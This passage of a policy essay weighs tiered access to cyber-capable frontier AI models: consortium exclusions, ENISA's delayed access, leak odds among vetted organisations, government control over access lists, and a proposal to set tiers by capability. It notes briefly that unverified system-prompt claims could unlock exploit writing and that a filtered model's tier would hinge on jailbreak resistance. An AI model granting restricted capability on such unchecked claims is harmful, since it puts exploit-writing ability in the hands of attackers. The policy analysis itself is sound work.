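Giving selected defenders a head start leaves everyone else behind. The Council on Foreign Relations described Glasswing as "an elite and limited commercial consortium" and noted that it excluded OpenAI. Zhipu made a similar complaint when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, according to Baptista and Chen.

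Defenders without access to restricted models can use open-weight ones, and price is not the main obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

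In the nine-month example, an excluded tester and an ordinary attacker each complete 25% of tasks at launch with the free tool, while an attacker with a borrowed account completes 70%. A leak therefore hurts excluded defenders most, because attackers can use the restricted capability against them while they lack it themselves. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe raises a related concern that attackers can now run capable open-weight models out of sight while defenders wait for permission to use Mythos.

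Anthropic has answered part of the objection by opening Defense Access to individuals, including volunteers, but independent testers still cannot apply for Red Team Access, no matter how skilled they are.

Foreign public bodies have had more difficulty getting access. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Glasswing at the end of May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June, but according to Agence Europe, the two sides had yet to agree on terms. The US order followed on 12 June. ENISA lost promised access rather than a tool it was already using, although Constantin's article describes it as "cut off".

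ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around September, for defensive use only and without the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks when its weights came out in November. ENISA therefore had access for roughly two months of Mythos 5's lead of about five months. The European Commission is working with ENISA on its own plan for structured access, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

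### Too much faith in vetting

Defenders may also plan around a head start they don't have. Glasswing grew to roughly 200 organisations. If each had a 1% chance of leaking access within five months, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. So a hospital that delays an urgent repair because "only vetted users have Mythos" is making a mistake, even if the vetting is very good.

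Still, one leak is much less harmful than a public release. It may give one group access for two weeks, whereas published weights give everyone permanent access. Vetting is worthwhile if it greatly reduces the number of attackers with the capability, even if some still get it. But defenders should not count on the tier to give them time to prepare. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

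### Power over the list

Tiers let a few companies decide who can defend themselves with the best tools, and the June order showed that one government can overrule those companies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Washington had shown it could determine access to frontier AI and cut that access off instantly. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

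An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes the idea of an American kill switch aimed at Europe. It argues that the shutdown was global and that the order probably singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That explanation of the motive is reasonable, but a European hospital still loses the model.

Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers rather than developers, under shared international standards. This would make it harder for a company to favour its customers or exclude a rival, but a government could still restrict a company within its borders. Open-weight models limit that power because nobody can recall them, but that also means criminals can keep using them.

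### Can a declared purpose lower the tier?

Toh and Jain also propose rating a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier. A company that sells a Mythos-class model as a school tutor would still have to restrict it as a Mythos-class model, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands".

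This rule concerns what a system is offered for, not what a particular user wants to do with it. The access programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI therefore don't necessarily break the rule by loosening safeguards for applicants who describe their work. Toh and Jain's top tier is itself for vetted organisations and purposes. Red Team Access fits well because the model stays restricted and the applicant's purpose helps to decide who may use it. Defense Access fits less well because it also admits individuals who show a passport and describe their own work.

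A developer's system prompt is a clearer problem because it can contain claims that no one has checked. A claim that all users are nurses may justify franker answers about drug doses. But if a similar claim unlocked exploit writing, an unverified statement of purpose would have lowered the access tier required for it.

Fable is the hardest case because it is as capable as Mythos but has a filter. If regulators measured the model without the filter, Fable would belong in the top tier and the public could not use it. If they measured it with the filter, its tier would depend on how well the filter resists jailbreaks, and they would have to retest it after every change.

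The rule's threshold also needs to rise as downloadable models improve. With a fixed threshold, a hosted model as capable as Mythos 5 would stay restricted even though anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Honest users would still have to apply for access, which wouldn't stop attackers from using the download.
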